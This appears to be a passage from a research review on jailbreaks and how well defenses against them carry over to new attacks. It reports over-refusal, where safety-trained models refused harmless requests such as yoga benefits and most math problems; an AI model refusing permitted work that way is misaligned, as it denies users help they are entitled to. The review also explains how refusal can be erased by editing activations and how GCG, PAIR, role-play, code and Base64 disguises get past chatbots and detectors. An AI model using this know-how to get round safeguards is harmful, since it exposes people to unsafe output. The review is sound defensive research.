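| Plain question about opening hours (in training) | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Poem asking for the recipe (new) | Refuse | Refuse | Answer |
| Pirate story asking about opening hours (new) | Answer | Answer | Refuse |

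Nothing in the training data favors the first rule, and the second may be easier to learn because pirate talk is easy to spot. Howe and colleagues suspected something similar when small classifiers gained some protection from training on random strings. Antibodies can fail in a similar way when they bind an epitope that later strains of a virus lose.

The bakery can rule out the second rule by adding plain requests for the recipe, which the chatbot should refuse, and harmless pirate stories, which it should answer. The plain requests show that the danger doesn't depend on pirates, and the stories that pirates alone aren't dangerous. The bakery needs both, because without the stories the chatbot could learn to refuse any request that mentions the recipe or pirates.

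Even the first rule works only if the chatbot recognizes what the customer wants. If a customer writes a request for the recipe in a cipher and the chatbot doesn't connect the message with the recipe, it won't apply the rule.

### A direction for refusal

Researchers can look for signs of what a model has learned in its activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. A direction in activation space is a particular pattern of change across those numbers.

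Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average activation from the other:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

They did this at every layer, for each of the tokens that separate the user's instruction from the reply, and used other instructions to pick the most effective difference. To test it, they erased it from every activation $x$:

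$$x' = x - (\hat{r}\cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1, so the edit removes the part of $x$ along $r$. Before the edit, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Afterwards they refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers. Adding $r$ instead made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, one refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

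An optimized string of the GCG type seems to act on the refusal direction, though the evidence here comes from one string in one small model. Arditi and colleagues added the string to 128 harmful instructions in a model with 1.8 billion parameters. The refusal direction in the model's activations fell to about the level seen with harmless instructions, while random strings of the same length had little effect. The parts of the model that contributed most to the direction had shifted their attention from the instruction to the string.

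These experiments show what can turn refusal on or off, but not what the model detected before it refused. Arditi and colleagues note that the direction might represent harm or danger rather than refusal. Either of the bakery chatbot's rules could activate the same refusal direction.

A single direction is also too simple an account of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of tasks the model can't do. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Yet adding almost any of them had the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless.

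By contrast, erasing the direction for one kind of refusal turned less than a quarter of refusals into answers in 27 of 33 cases across three models. Erasing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 70% to 87% of refusals into answers. The different kinds of refusal evidently have something in common that examples of a single kind capture poorly.

### Jailbreak vectors and probes

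In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) tested whether dissimilar jailbreaks change a model's activations in similar ways. They applied 25 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful prompts on four chat models. For each type that worked well, they computed a jailbreak vector, the average difference between the activations with the jailbreak and without it. They then took 20 successful jailbreaks of each type, subtracted one of the vectors from the model's activations as it replied, and counted how many jailbreaks still succeeded.

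Subtracting the GCG vector stopped every jailbreak of every type in the three models where GCG worked well enough to build that vector. The least effective vector in any model let about 14% through. Subtracting a random vector of the same size let 57% to 71% through, so disturbing the model explains some of the effect, but not most of it. Each average includes jailbreaks of the vector's own type, but that is only one of 12 to 14 types, so it can't explain the result.

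Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods and trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict from the prompt alone whether a jailbreak would succeed. With familiar methods, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% of the time on two others, compared with 50% for guessing.

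Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods and left each one out of training in turn. The probes' average accuracy on the omitted method was typically under 70%, and individual probes often did worse than guessing. The probes did consistently better only for a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt, and present this as a challenge to the work of Arditi and Ball.

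The two experiments measure different things, however. Ball and colleagues tested whether the same push restores refusal after different jailbreaks. Kirch and colleagues tested whether successful prompts of different types share the same warning signs. Jailbreaks could disrupt refusal in different ways, so that learning the warning signs of one type wouldn't help detect another, while a strong enough push toward refusal could still stop them all.

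Joad's results make this explanation more plausible, since pushing along almost any refusal-related direction had the same effect. They also weaken the case that jailbreak vectors capture something specific to jailbreaks, because a push that makes a model refuse nearly everything will stop jailbreaks too.

The probes may also have failed partly for lack of data. On one of the Llama models, the most successful method worked on only 14% of prompts, or about 42 out of 300, and the median method worked on 2%. On the Mistral model, the probes had many more successes to learn from. Kirch and colleagues accept that jailbreaks may share features that their probes couldn't detect.

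*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) provides clearer evidence of a classifier learning the wrapping of a request. Its probes had an easier task, telling harmful requests from harmless ones. They were right at least 98% of the time on new examples from the collections used in training, but caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two other collections.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar, such as changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread. The probes correctly labeled only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. After they rephrased some of the harmless versions, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had mostly learned how harmful requests in the training collection were phrased.

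A probe can make this mistake even if the underlying model represents harm well. The probe is trained only to separate two collections of text, and if one contains questions and the other contains instructions, grammar may be enough to tell them apart. The result therefore shows how easily training can produce the wrong rule, but it doesn't show that chatbots trained to refuse have learned the same rule.

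### Recognition without refusal

A model can recognize a harmful request and still comply. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, build on a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. The harm signal appears at the end of the user's request and the refusal signal just before the reply. Chua and colleagues measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B under three kinds of successful jailbreak:

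| Jailbreak | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Persona (DAN) | Present | Suppressed |
| Rewording (PAIR) | Suppressed | Present |
| Request disguised as code (CodeAttack) | Suppressed | Suppressed |

PAIR prompts succeeded even though the refusal signal was present, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single direction determines whether a model refuses. The differences between the three could help explain why Kirch's probes transferred badly. For example, a probe that had learned to detect a weak refusal signal would misclassify PAIR prompts.

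Role-play has since had a closer look. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and gave both to four models, with and without role-play. Role-play cut the models' refusal rates on harmful requests from between 41% and 99% to between 0% and 10%. In three of the models, Chowdhury and colleagues then measured how much of the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests survived:

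$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\|r\|^2}$$

Here $r$ is the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests without role-play, and $\delta$ is the same difference with role-play. A $\rho$ of 1 means the original difference remains at full strength, and 0 means it is gone. For requests that the models stopped refusing, $\rho$ was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request itself but only 0.09 to 0.14 where the answer begins. For requests they still refused, $\rho$ was 0.26 to 0.30 where the answer begins. In two of the models the comparison also removed a system prompt, but the third, which never had one, showed the same pattern.

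In such an attack, the chatbot detects that the request is harmful but complies anyway. Training against the attack may therefore strengthen the link between detection and refusal rather than teach the model to detect anything new. This would explain why Obidov and colleagues could protect chatbots almost as well by training on plain harmful requests as on jailbreaks.

It also casts doubt on Ball and colleagues' finding that most successful jailbreaks make a prompt look less harmful to the model. They took their main measurement at the end of the instruction, at a token that Arditi and colleagues link to refusal. When they averaged over the whole instruction instead, the reduction in perceived harmfulness was smaller in most models. Part of the reduction in their main measurement may therefore reflect a failure to refuse rather than a failure to recognize harm.

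A stronger push toward refusal can also make a model refuse harmless requests. When Chowdhury and colleagues edited activations to undo the effect of the fictional scenario, the refusal rate for the matching harmless requests rose by 33.5 percentage points in a Llama model and by 87.4 in a Gemma model.

### Harmless cues that trigger refusals

Ordinary refusal training can cause the same problem. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces over-refusal to harmless details in harmful training examples. One example is a request for instructions on breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents from an office. Only the breaking in and the stealing are harmful, but the training pairs the whole request with a refusal. Filing cabinets and offices can therefore also become cues to refuse, which the paper calls refusal triggers.

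They had another language model remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep everything else, so the example became a question about getting documents from the cabinet legally. An uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 4% of these harmless requests before safety training. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all of the harmless ones. With general harmless examples mixed into the training, it refused 71%, and 45% when the requests were rewritten to be much less like the originals. The model had learned to refuse harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, though it refused fewer when the resemblance was weaker.

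The remedy resembles the harmless pirate stories in the bakery example. Xue and colleagues trained one copy of the model with about 22,000 general harmless examples and another with only 248 that matched the triggers. The table gives percentages.

| Harmless examples in training | Everyday requests refused | Math problems refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 5.0 | 0.0 | 85.7 |
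| 22,000 general examples | 57.2 | 95.8 | 1.4 |
| 248 matched examples | 21.1 | 1.0 | 8.0 |

The matched examples removed most of the over-refusal, but the model also answered more harmful requests. Some of the protection in the second row probably came from the model refusing almost anything, including 96% of grade-school math problems. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so the figures are approximate.

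Their triggers were details of ordinary requests, not the framing used in jailbreaks. But the wording of a role-play scenario is also a harmless detail that appears alongside harmful requests, and training could link it to refusal in the same way. Cao and colleagues avoided over-refusal by including thousands of harmless requests written like jailbreaks in the training data.

### Stock refusals

Refusal training can also teach a model to write a narrow range of replies. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots' replies to 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common five-word opening accounted for about 1% of replies to the harmless instructions, but half of Llama 3's replies to the harmful ones began with "I cannot provide information".

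Zhang and colleagues argue that such refusals are outliers, isolated from the rest of the model's behavior. To test this, they trained a model to answer harmful prompts with a fixed refusal, a fixed but unrelated sentence, or a safe reply written for each prompt. The model learned both fixed sentences within about 100 training steps and also gave them in response to new harmful prompts. It had learned when to produce a particular sentence, and it made little difference whether that sentence was a refusal.

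A stock refusal is the same for every harmful prompt, so a model can learn it from any cue that those prompts share. That may make it easier for the model to learn to recognize the jailbreak's format instead of the harmful request. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this with new families of jailbreak, but they found that safe behavior mostly doesn't survive further training on harmless data. In Llama 3 8B, that further training raised the rate of harmful replies from 42% to 80% if the model had been trained with stock refusals, and from 35% to 61% if it had been trained with replies that explain why the request is harmful.

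Explanatory replies left all three tested models safer than stock refusals did at both stages. But in two of the models, harmful replies rose by about as much with explanations as with stock refusals (30 points against 26 in one, 60 against 63 in the other). With explanations, those two ended up safer because they started safer, so the evidence that explanations make safety training last longer is mixed.

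### Which new jailbreaks an old defense should stop

An old defense should do best against a new jailbreak that leaves the request recognizable and works by weakening refusal. Persona attacks seem to work this way, and GCG may too. Training on one such attack can strengthen refusal in general, which would help against the others. The evidence for this is fairly good. Ball's vectors worked across many types of jailbreak, and training on plain requests protected Obidov's chatbots against most of the attacks tested.

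The same defense should do worse against a jailbreak that keeps the model from recognizing harm, such as a request disguised as code, because a stronger link between recognition and refusal doesn't help when the model fails to recognize the harm. This prediction is much less certain because it rests on a few attacks in small models and doesn't explain why training on GCG strings protected a chatbot much better against PAIR than against PAP, even though both attacks reword the request.

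The mix of examples in the training data probably matters more than the family of the attack. If a wrapping appears only with harmful requests, training doesn't teach the model to separate the wrapping from the request. The model may then miss a harmful request in a new wrapping and refuse harmless requests in the old one. Experiments on chatbots directly support the prediction that it will refuse harmless requests, while the best evidence that it will miss harmful ones comes from probes.

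Learning the wrapping can explain why protection doesn't carry over to new attacks, but it doesn't by itself explain negative transfer. A bakery chatbot that has learned only to refuse pirate stories will answer the poem just as it would have before training. To become more vulnerable, it would have to learn something else, such as that a message without pirate talk is safe.

All of this evidence comes from open models, most with 7 to 14 billion parameters. None of these studies trained a chatbot on one family of jailbreaks and then used its activations to predict which other families it would resist. Developers can check which rule a model has learned by testing it on harmful requests in new jailbreaks and harmless requests in the jailbreaks it was trained to refuse, which doesn't require examining the model's internals.

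## How do jailbreak detectors hold up as attacks change over time?

Many companies supplement a chatbot's own refusals with a detector, a separate classifier that reads each prompt (and sometimes the reply) and blocks what looks like an attack. Detectors are usually much smaller than the chatbots they protect, so developers can retrain them far more often.

A detector gives each prompt a score and flags those above a threshold. Its false negative rate is the share of attacks it misses, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces the false negative rate but raises the false positive rate, so false negative rates are comparable only when measured at the same false positive rate. Even small changes in the false positive rate matter, because harmless prompts far outnumber attacks. A service that receives a million harmless prompts a day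 would flag 10,000 of them at a false positive rate of 1%, and 1,000 at 0.1%.

### Random splits and splits by date

Researchers often test a detector by shuffling a collection of prompts, training on one part and testing on the rest. Both parts then include attacks from the same months, some of them nearly identical. Developers can't train on next month's attacks, so this test makes a detector look better than it would be in use. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) therefore recommends that any study making claims about future performance split its data by date, training on older examples and testing on newer ones.

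However, a split by date doesn't guarantee that the test set contains new kinds of attack. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) compared random and date-based splits on network intrusion detectors. One neural network caught 99.9% of attacks with a random split. With a split by date, it trained on the earliest 70% of examples from every attack family and still caught 96.2% of the later ones. When the researchers instead kept a whole family out of training, it caught only 25.8% of that family on average.

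### Ten months of jailbreaks

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a public log of chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the team checked these by hand because many of the original labels were wrong.

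The other 3,000 are simulated. JailbreakChat was a website where people posted jailbreak templates and voted on them. Piet and colleagues took 76 templates from archived copies of the site and drew ten a day. About half the time, they favored templates with the most votes, as a newcomer might, and the rest of the time they favored those gaining votes fastest, as an experienced user might. They put a different harmful request into each copy. Two templates were never drawn, so the 3,000 prompts repeat 74 templates about 40 times each on average. All the jailbreaks are single messages written by people and meant to work with any harmful request.

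The team fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to detect jailbreaks, using only the first month of data. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Templates from the first month could turn up again later, so the miss rate on new templates may be much higher than the average. If 80% of the last month's attacks had used familiar templates and the detector had caught them all, it would have missed 27.5% of the rest.

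### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Paying people to label every new prompt for weekly retraining would be very expensive, so Piet and colleagues used human labels only for the first month of data. Each week after that, the current detector labeled the new prompts, and the team added them to the training data and trained a new detector on everything collected so far.

The table gives the percentage of attacks missed at each false positive rate.

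| Detector | Period tested | Missed at 1% | Missed at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month only | All later months | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| First month only | Last month | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Retrained weekly, human labels | All later months | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Retrained weekly, own labels | All later months | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Retrained weekly, own labels | Last month | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The detector learned as well from its own labels as from human ones. Piet and colleagues attribute this to the slow pace at which jailbreaks change. A new jailbreak usually resembles older ones, so the detector can recognize it by the familiar part and then learn the unfamiliar part from the same example. Memory B cells adapt in a similar way when a new strain still shares an epitope with an old one.

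If a jailbreak has no familiar part, the detector will label it harmless and then train on that mistake. Self-labeling also worked less well when the first detector was weaker. With only one week of human labels, a detector that then retrained weekly on its own labels missed 2.5% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 2.0% without retraining and 0.2% with human labels throughout. At a 0.3% false positive rate, self-labeling reduced misses from 4.5% without retraining to 2.7%. The team ran these tests only once, and the detector without retraining varied by about two points in their main experiment, so it isn't clear that self-labeling ever made detection worse. The evidence that human labels worked better than self-labeling is stronger.

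A poor start can have lasting effects this way. But they come from wrong labels rather than from the first attacks, since the detector with human labels did equally well whether it started with a week or a month of data.

Piet and colleagues then tested the self-trained detector on two kinds of automated attack that were absent from their collection. They made 1,200 prompts with GCG's gibberish strings and 1,600 with AutoDAN. The detector caught 12% of the GCG prompts and 9% of the AutoDAN ones. Ten months of updates had kept it current with human-written templates but gave it little protection against these automated attacks.

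### Active monitoring

To find attacks that the detector misses, the same team developed active monitoring, which looks at what a prompt does instead of how it reads. It has three steps:

1. A moderation system checks whether the chatbot's reply was harmful. If it wasn't, the process stops.
2. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request inside it. It did this correctly in 95% of test cases.
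3. The monitor puts ten other harmful requests into the jailbreak, each about a different type of harm, and sends the results to a small chatbot. If the replies contain at least five types of harm, the monitor counts the prompt as a jailbreak.

The ten requests cover different harms because a chatbot sometimes ignores the new request and answers the original one again. All ten replies would then contain the same type of harm, so the monitor wouldn't wrongly flag the prompt as a general-purpose jailbreak.

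At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 18.5% of all jailbreaks, while the retrained detector missed 0.2%. Active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful reply. But it did better on unfamiliar attacks that drew a harmful reply, catching 79% of GCG prompts and 51% of AutoDAN prompts, while the detector caught 14% and 10%. Most of active monitoring's remaining misses came from the second step, because the language model had trouble separating gibberish from the request.

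Active monitoring needs no training on jailbreaks, so it cannot be biased toward old ones. But it is slow and acts only after the chatbot has replied. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag possible new attacks for human analysts, who can add them to the detector's training data.

### What the rising miss rate proves

The retrained detectors missed only 0.3% of the later jailbreaks, so the problem was the old training data, not any inherent difficulty in detecting these attacks. But the retrained detectors had far more data as well as newer data, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the examples' age from the effects of their number and variety.

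One result suggests that the number of training attacks mattered little. Without retraining, a detector that started with one week of data missed 2.0% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, the same as one that started with a month. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, the extra data reduced misses only from 4.5% to 3.1%. The effect of variety remains untested. A proper control would be a detector trained on as many attacks as the first month contained, but from a much wider range of templates, none of them in the test set. If it missed fewer late attacks, the first month's data were too narrow. That would still mean that protection failed to carry over to late attacks, rather than that training made the detector worse at catching them.

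To show that training on early jailbreaks did harm, researchers would have to compare the first-month detector with one that had never trained on them. The closest comparison is with Prompt Guard, a ready-made detector from Meta. At a false positive rate of 1%, Prompt Guard missed 13.1% of attacks, while the first-month detector missed 2.0%. The two detectors differ in many ways, but the comparison gives no sign that training on early jailbreaks did harm.

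The results don't show first-exposure bias either. The detectors retrained with human labels had the early attacks in their training data and still learned to detect the later ones almost perfectly. But each new detector trained on old and new attacks together, so it didn't really see either kind first.

JailbreakChat voters favored prompts that worked on chatbots, not prompts that beat this detector, so the selection of attacks distorts the result less here than it could elsewhere. Selecting prompts this way also makes the test easier, and Piet and colleagues explicitly assume that attackers don't adapt to the detector. Defenses that looked strong against fixed sets of prompts often fail when researchers let attackers adapt.

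### Leaving out whole collections

Newer studies have tested detectors on prompts from unfamiliar sources. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined about 105,000 harmful and harmless prompts from 18 collections. The detectors were probes, and Fomin measured them by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

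A probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same collections. The score fell to 0.912 when Fomin left each collection out of training in turn and tested on it. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points on a 100-point scale. Accuracy fell much more on some collections than on others, from 94.5% to 69.1% on one but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

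The drop may be partly due to probes learning to recognize which collection a prompt comes from. Eleven of the collections contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe that recognizes one of them can classify its prompts correctly. A second classifier could identify a prompt's collection 96.6% of the time. The probes in *False Sense of Security* similarly learned the phrasing of their training collections. But when Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular collections, the score hardly changed, so these features alone don't explain the drop.

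Fomin also left out whole categories of attack. Accuracy on plain harmful requests fell from 71.1% with one collection left out to 44.6% with the whole category left out. Accuracy on jailbreaks fell only from 70.8% to 69.8%.

The probe detected attacks in LLMail, a collection of emails with hidden malicious instructions, 9.9 points better after Fomin removed two other collections of hidden instructions from its training data. Training on those related attacks had apparently made the probe worse at detecting these emails, which fits the definition of negative transfer. But this is only one case, and most collections showed the opposite. The probe's accuracy on LLMail was also unstable, rising from 71% to 84% when the probe read activations at an earlier layer.

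Ready-made detectors also have trouble with unfamiliar prompts. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama Guard 100 harmful requests, and it caught 72. When they disguised the same requests, it caught 50 that a template had split into pieces, 20 surrounded by code and 12 written in Base64, a simple text encoding. The requests were the same each time, so the disguises must have caused the drop.

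*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a larger drop that is harder to interpret. A detector called Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of 1,300 published prompts but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. It may have overfitted to public prompts, but the new prompts may also have been harder for any detector, because they hid their purpose in a professional setting while the published ones were openly harmful.

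### Noticing new attacks

Developers can update a detector only after they notice a new attack. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, built a monitor that checks a sequence of attack prompts and raises an alarm when none of the known attack methods explains them. They tested it on eleven methods, leaving out one at a time. The version that used the whole sequence detected the omitted method 64.8% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the version that used only the latest prompts. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 sequences that used a single known method.

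New methods that resembled a known one were the hardest to notice. A defense against the known method may also stop a similar new one, so a missed alarm is dangerous only when the attack also gets past the defense. Sending every prompt that came after an alarm for stricter review raised the share of successful attacks that Prompt Guard 2 intercepted from 30.4% to between 37.4% and 40.0%, assuming that the review stops them.

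AdaptiveGuard, developed by Yang and colleagues, flags individual prompts that are unlike its training data and then trains on them. It reached its best performance against a new attack after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard. Its score on familiar prompts varied by only about 0.4% during the updates, so it showed little sign of forgetting.

### Developers' updates

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor updates a detector that its customers use. Staff collect at least 30 examples of a new threat. Language models then write about 4,000 training prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless. When the threat is a new jailbreak technique, the harmless prompts use the same disguise as the harmful ones, like the harmless pirate stories in the bakery example. An update takes 16 to 24 hours,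 compared with 40 to 90 hours of manual work before. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over.

Ming and colleagues also found that the detector errs in a consistent direction on an unfamiliar threat, either blocking too much or missing too much. They correct this by adjusting the training data to focus on the more common error. This is a bias in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't show that past attacks caused it, because any detector with a fixed threshold can start to make one kind of error more often when its inputs change.

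Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers, a set of jailbreak detectors, on synthetic examples it generates from written rules about what is allowed. According to Anthropic, the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the company later tested these classifiers again, found two classes of attack that got through, and built a more robust generation that also flags fewer harmless prompts. Attackers can evidently find gaps even in a detector built largely from rules, so a successful new attack doesn't prove that a defense was trained too narrowly on old ones. To find such gaps, Anthropic pays people who report general-purpose jailbreaks and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets.

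### A memory of rules

In *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Hu and Hooi (2026) store written rules learned from past attacks and leave the chatbot's weights unchanged. When a jailbreak succeeds, a language model describes how the harmful request was disguised and writes a rule against that disguise, such as refusing requests for harmful instructions made through layers of fictional characters. For each later prompt, the system identifies the type of disguise, retrieves up to two matching rules and decides whether to refuse.

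The defense worked well within each attack family. On Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rate fell from 57.0% to 1.4% for CodeChameleon, which hides requests in code, and from 27.0% to 1.1% for ReNeLLM. On a Gemini model, attacks from all four families tested almost never succeeded after the first 20 prompts.

But Hu and Hooi emptied the memory before each new family, so they never tested rules learned from one family on a later one. The results therefore can't show whether old rules help or hinder. They also claim that the defense withstands attacks that combine several disguises, but they give no figures.

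The only test with rules from all four families used harmless questions from XSTest. The system refused 3.6% of them with an empty memory and 9.6% with the full one. Hu and Hooi blame the step that names the disguise, which wrongly flagged phrases such as "kill a process" as attacks, but the system still refused more of the same questions when the memory was full.

Old rules could also keep the system from learning new ones, because it writes a rule only after an attack succeeds. If an old rule stops most versions of a new attack, the system has few failures to learn from, much as existing antibodies can hide a virus from new B cells. Hu and Hooi could test this without any training by running all four families through one memory in different orders.

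## Do neural networks stay biased toward what they learned first?

Researchers have studied whether early training limits what a neural network can learn later, using photographs, simulated robots and ordinary text. None of these experiments tested a defense against attacks, but they give an idea of how much the order of training can matter and what removes the effect.

### Warm-starting

A company that receives data gradually can retrain its model from scratch each time new data arrive, or it can continue training its existing model, which is called warm-starting. Warm-starting is meant to save time, but Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that it reduces accuracy. They trained networks on a random half of a picture collection until the networks stopped improving, then continued training them on the whole collection. For comparison, they trained new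 networks on only the whole collection. The table gives the percentage of new pictures that each network classified correctly.

| Pictures | Network | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 18 layers | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18 layers | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| House numbers | 18 layers | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| House numbers | 3 layers | 76.7 | 69.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Logistic regression | 33.8 | 33.3 |

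The warm-started networks fitted their training pictures as well as the fresh networks did, so they were less accurate only on new pictures. Both halves of the training data came from the same collection, so the first half contained nothing misleading. Logistic regression lost almost no accuracy from warm-starting, probably because its training has a single best solution that it can reach from any starting point.

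Training on the first half for only a few epochs (passes through the data) was enough to lower the final accuracy. Some combinations of settings did let warm-started networks catch up, but only by forgetting what they had learned first. They then took about as long to train as fresh networks, and their final weights hardly resembled their starting weights. Ash and Adams also tried adversarial training as a general aid to learning, but it didn't close the gap. Multiplying all the weights by a number below 1, such as 0.6, and adding a little random noise before each new round did work. When pictures arrived 1,000 at a time, this method matched the accuracy of retraining from scratch and took much less time.

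### Critical learning periods

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, had earlier found a larger loss of accuracy when training began with blurred pictures. They blurred the CIFAR-10 photographs by shrinking them to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging them again, trained a network on them, and then trained it on the sharp originals for 160 more epochs. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up with one trained only on sharp pictures, and in the worst case it made three times as many errors. Kittens that grow up with one eye covered lose sharpness of vision in a similar way, and biologists call the window in which this happens a critical period.

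Achille and colleagues blurred the training images for 40 epochs, starting at different points in training. The blur did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, and late blur did little or nothing. This is good evidence that timing matters, because the amount of blurred training was the same each time.

The kind of early data mattered too. Networks first trained on upside-down pictures or scrambled labels recovered fully once the team corrected the fault. Pure noise did less lasting harm than blur, even though it contains no information about the pictures. Achille and colleagues suggest that this is because a network trained on blurred pictures wrongly learns that pictures have no fine detail.

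### Primacy bias in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Many agents store their experiences and train on them repeatedly, so they train on the earliest ones most often. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) defines "primacy bias" as a tendency to overfit these early experiences in a way that damages later learning.

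Nikishin and colleagues let an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, updated its networks 100,000 times on those alone, and then resumed normal training. The agent still hadn't recovered after almost a million more steps. In another experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step performed badly, but a fresh agent that started with the failed agent's stored experiences learned quickly, so the problem was the network, not the data. The researchers therefore periodically reset some or all of an agent's layers while keeping its stored experiences. On a set of simulated control tasks, this raised one algorithm's typical score from 501 to 656.

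Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the first experiment on a simpler task and explained the result differently. During the long run of early updates, the agent's estimates of future reward grew far too large, even for situations in its training data, which an overfitted network should get right. Most agents did learn eventually, though slowly. When Hussing and colleagues rescaled the network's internal features to a fixed length, the estimates stayed reasonable and the agents began learning as soon as normal training resumed. The same inflated estimates also appeared at arbitrary times in ordinary training, so at least part of the apparent bias toward first experiences was a more general instability.

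### Restarting the learning rate

The losses in image classifiers are easier to reverse than they first seemed. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (Pawlak, 2025) reproduced both the blur experiment and the warm-starting experiment with the same network and settings. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, fell by 3% per epoch, as is common. After 100 epochs of blurred pictures, the network therefore began training on sharp ones with steps only about 5% of their original size.

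When Pawlak reset the learning rate to its starting value at that point, the loss from warm-starting disappeared and the loss from blur nearly disappeared. Smaller resets recovered less. A falling learning rate can't be the whole cause, because Achille and colleagues also found a critical period when the learning rate was constant.

Growing weights may explain some of the rest. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, measure the size of a step relative to the size of the weights. For plain gradient descent in a network whose output doesn't depend on the overall scale of its weights, this effective learning rate is

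$$\tilde{\eta} = \frac{\eta}{\|\theta\|^2}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\|\theta\|$ is the overall size of the weights. If the weights double in size, the effective rate falls to a quarter, even if nobody changes the setting. Lyle and colleagues held the weights at their original size and raised the learning rate again when new data arrived. Networks that had started with 10% or 50% of CIFAR-10 then ended up as accurate as networks that had all of it from the start.

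However, a network can be accurate on average and still be biased by its early training. In one of Pawlak's experiments, only some categories had corrupted pictures at first. The final network was accurate overall, but it often misclassified pictures from the other categories as belonging to the ones that had been corrupted. Pawlak reports that restarting the learning rate helps less with this kind of damage.

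### Primacy sensitivity in small networks

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, asked whether larger networks are less affected by what they learn first. They compare two networks of the same size. One trains on the target data in the first phase and the other trains on different data, and both then go through the same second phase, made up mostly of target data. Primacy sensitivity is the gap in target loss that remains:

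$$\Delta_{\text{prim}}(N) = \lim_{t\to\infty}\Big[\ell\big(\theta^{(N)}_{\text{other first}}(t)\big) - \ell\big(\theta^{(N)}_{\text{target first}}(t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $t$ is the number of training steps and $\ell$ is the loss on the target data. A positive value means that training on other data first did lasting harm. Because training can't continue forever, Harwani and Zheng stop when performance on the target data has leveled off.

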